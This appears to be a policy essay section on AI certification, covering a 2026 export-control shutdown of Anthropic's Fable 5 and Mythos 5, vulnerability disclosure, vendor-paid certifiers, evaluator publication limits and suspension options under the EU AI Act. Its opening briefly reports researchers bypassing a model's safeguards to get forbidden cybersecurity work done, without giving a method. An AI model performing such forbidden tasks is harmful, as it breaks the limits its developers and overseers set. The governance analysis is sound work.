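On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to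 an AI model, and Harvard Law Review considers those controls a strained fit for the purpose.

Users lost Fable 5 but could still use other models. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new sessions moved to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed until their developers chose another model. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* adds that customers who had upgraded after 9 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by about 20 June. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. The disruption would probably have been much worse after a year.

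The government restored access in stages. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Mythos 5 returned first to a list of trusted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic agreed to search for security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

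The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not obey it without cutting off Americans too. A certification body should check that a vendor can apply a partial restriction before imposing it at short notice.

It is also unclear how much the shutdown improved safety. Anthropic said that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, attackers lost little during the 19 days, and the shutdown mostly burdened legitimate users. The benefit of acting fast depends on what people will use instead, as in the break-even calculation for remediation windows.

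Anthropic said that the government had not told it specifically what the government's concern was. A vendor without those details cannot easily repair the fault or show that the authority is mistaken. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that governments may review powerful models in secret, but argues that they should publish their thresholds and deadlines. Export rules for encryption, for instance, stated which key lengths they covered, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The Center for American Progress argues that the June action turned a voluntary review framework into de facto licensing. The administration had still not released that framework in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). An AI certification body can follow De Mooy's advice by publishing a list of faults that lead to immediate suspension,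 without describing how to exploit them.

Sudden shutdowns may also make customers reluctant to rely on a vendor. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI. Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone can download and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai must have built the model well before the order, so the timing shows how a competitor used the news, not that customers had left.

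### When publicity does harm

The EAC keeps its formal investigations of voting systems confidential until the report is complete. Its manual warns that incomplete or unsubstantiated information could confuse the public and needlessly reduce confidence in systems in use, which could affect how elections are run and how many people vote. These are good reasons in an election, because voters cannot choose a different machine and a correction after election day is too late.

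They are weaker for most AI systems. A hospital that hears of a possible fault can postpone a purchase or ask staff to double-check results, whether or not the fault turns out to be real. The EAC does not keep its investigations entirely secret either. During the one in Tennessee, it notified the two other states that had certified the same equipment.

The risk of helping attackers is a better reason for secrecy, but it applies only to some faults. Publishing the rate at which a face recognition system misses people at night does not help anyone get through a well-lit entrance. But if a printed pattern lets strangers through a locked door, the announcement should not describe the pattern until deployers have protected themselves. Attackers can learn even from a vague notice that there is a fault to find, so the certification body should give deployers a temporary safeguard, such as a guard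 at the door, by the time it publishes the notice.

The fear that vendors will stop reporting faults is harder to test, because an unreported fault leaves no public record. Let's Encrypt disclosed its bug within hours, even though the rules required it to revoke 3 million certificates. But certificate authorities are closely watched, and outsiders can search public logs for their mistakes. An AI vendor's faults may appear only in its own records, which would make them easier to hide.

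If a vendor sees a 20% chance that somebody else will discover a fault, it has a purely financial reason to report the fault only when getting caught would cost more than five times as much as reporting. A certification scheme can widen that gap by not fining vendors that promptly report honest mistakes and by recording in the registry that the vendor found the fault itself. It should not promise to delay protection for users in return, because they face the same danger whoever reports the fault.

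### Certifiers paid by vendors

A certification body that revokes a certificate may lose the customer who pays for it. Suppose a vendor pays €60,000 a year, and the certification body thinks that keeping a doubtful certificate in place has a 2% chance each year of causing a scandal that would cost it €2 million. Its expected loss is €40,000 a year, which is less than the fee, so it makes more money by leaving the certificate in place.

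Website certificates offer some evidence of this conflict. Most commercial authorities are paid by website owners, who want uninterrupted service, and Entrust kept failing to meet the industry's requirements until the browser makers intervened. But money cannot be the only cause of delay, since Let's Encrypt issues its certificates for free and still missed its deadline because it did not want to break more than a million websites.

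The browser makers could act against Entrust because website owners do not pay them for certificates. But when DigiCert asked about delaying revocation, Chrome's representatives said they could not grant an exception but did not tell DigiCert what to do. They later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties that affected critical infrastructure. An outside supervisor can therefore discourage commercial delays while still accepting some that protect the public.

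The AI Act worsens the conflict by letting vendors choose their notified body. A notifying authority could counter this by having another body recheck a random tenth of certificates each year. In the example, a €500,000 penalty for each certificate that the first body should have revoked would add €50,000 to its expected loss, bringing the total to €90,000. That is more than the vendor's fee, so revoking would be cheaper. The Act does not set out such a scheme, so member states would have to add it to their monitoring of notified bodies.

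An evaluator that refuses payment can still face pressure from the companies it evaluates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that offends a company could lose that access, which may be worth more to it than a fee. A certification body's contract with a vendor should therefore guarantee access for as long as the certificate lasts, and treat refusal of access as a ground for suspension.

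### Evaluators who need permission to publish

Outside evaluators may find a fault before the certification body does, but their contracts can limit what they publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

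OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* stresses that outside teams apply their own methods. But freedom to choose methods does not help a deployer if the evaluator is not allowed to publish its findings.

Redactions need not distort a report. METR staff member Sato said that METR's report on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. He said that these omissions had not affected the conclusions or tone, and he called the arrangement reasonable for a report that was not meant as formal oversight. Revoking a certificate is formal oversight, so the certification body should see the full evidence even if the public does not.

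Readers can judge a redacted report better if they know what kind of information is missing. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, METR discloses that it saw five passages that the public version omits. It also tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence.

AI certification schemes could set minimum terms for these contracts. An evaluator should always be free to report a suspected critical finding to the certification body in confidence, without the vendor's permission. The vendor could redact trade secrets and attack instructions but not the evaluator's conclusion, and any delay to publication should have a fixed limit, such as 30 days. Otherwise the certification body might renew a certificate while the vendor's lawyers have an unpublished report about the system's main fault.

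### Options between silence and immediate revocation

The certification body can separate the moment it protects people from the moment it publishes everything it knows.

| Option | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Staged notice | A confirmed fault that is not urgent, in a system many deployers need | The fault remains in use for longer |
| Private warning to deployers | A weakness that attackers could copy | The warning may leak, and new buyers do not receive it |
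| Immediate suspension, with details later | A serious danger | Outsiders cannot yet check the reasons |
| Temporary authorisation under Article 46 of the AI Act | A vital system that meets the requirements but lacks a certificate | It applies only in exceptional cases and in one country |

With staged notice, the certification body announces a revocation date but immediately stops new sales under the certificate. It can then regularly check which deployers have found a replacement, as Let's Encrypt does. One AI certificate usually covers all deployers, so the body cannot revoke it for each of them separately. But it can restrict the certificate to named deployers that have shown why they need more time, and shorten that list every week.

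A private warning works only for a limited time. If 50 deployers receive it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any week, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% after one week and 87% after four. The certification body should therefore set a publication date when it sends the warning, and publish sooner if the weakness becomes known. Until then, the vendor should pause sales so that new customers don't buy a system with a weakness that every existing customer knows about.

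Suspending the certificate immediately and publishing the details later suits a danger that cannot wait. The registry would list the certificate as suspended because of a serious security fault and include steps deployers can take to protect themselves. The vendor should get the full evidence the same day so that it can repair the system or appeal. The public should get the remaining details after the repair, or after 90 days if there is none, so that the vendor cannot keep the fault secret by never fixing it.

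A temporary authorisation under Article 46 helps in a different situation, when a vital system is still waiting for its normal assessment. A market surveillance authority can grant one, for its own country only, for exceptional reasons including public security and the protection of people's life and health, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

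In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may put a system into service and request authorisation during or after its use. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results.

Article 46 cannot help when a system has a confirmed critical fault. It is more useful when the vendor has repaired the system but the new assessment will take months, or when a certificate has lapsed because the notified body lost its designation. With an Article 46 authorisation, a border agency could legally start using the repaired system. An agency already using the system may not need the authorisation to continue.
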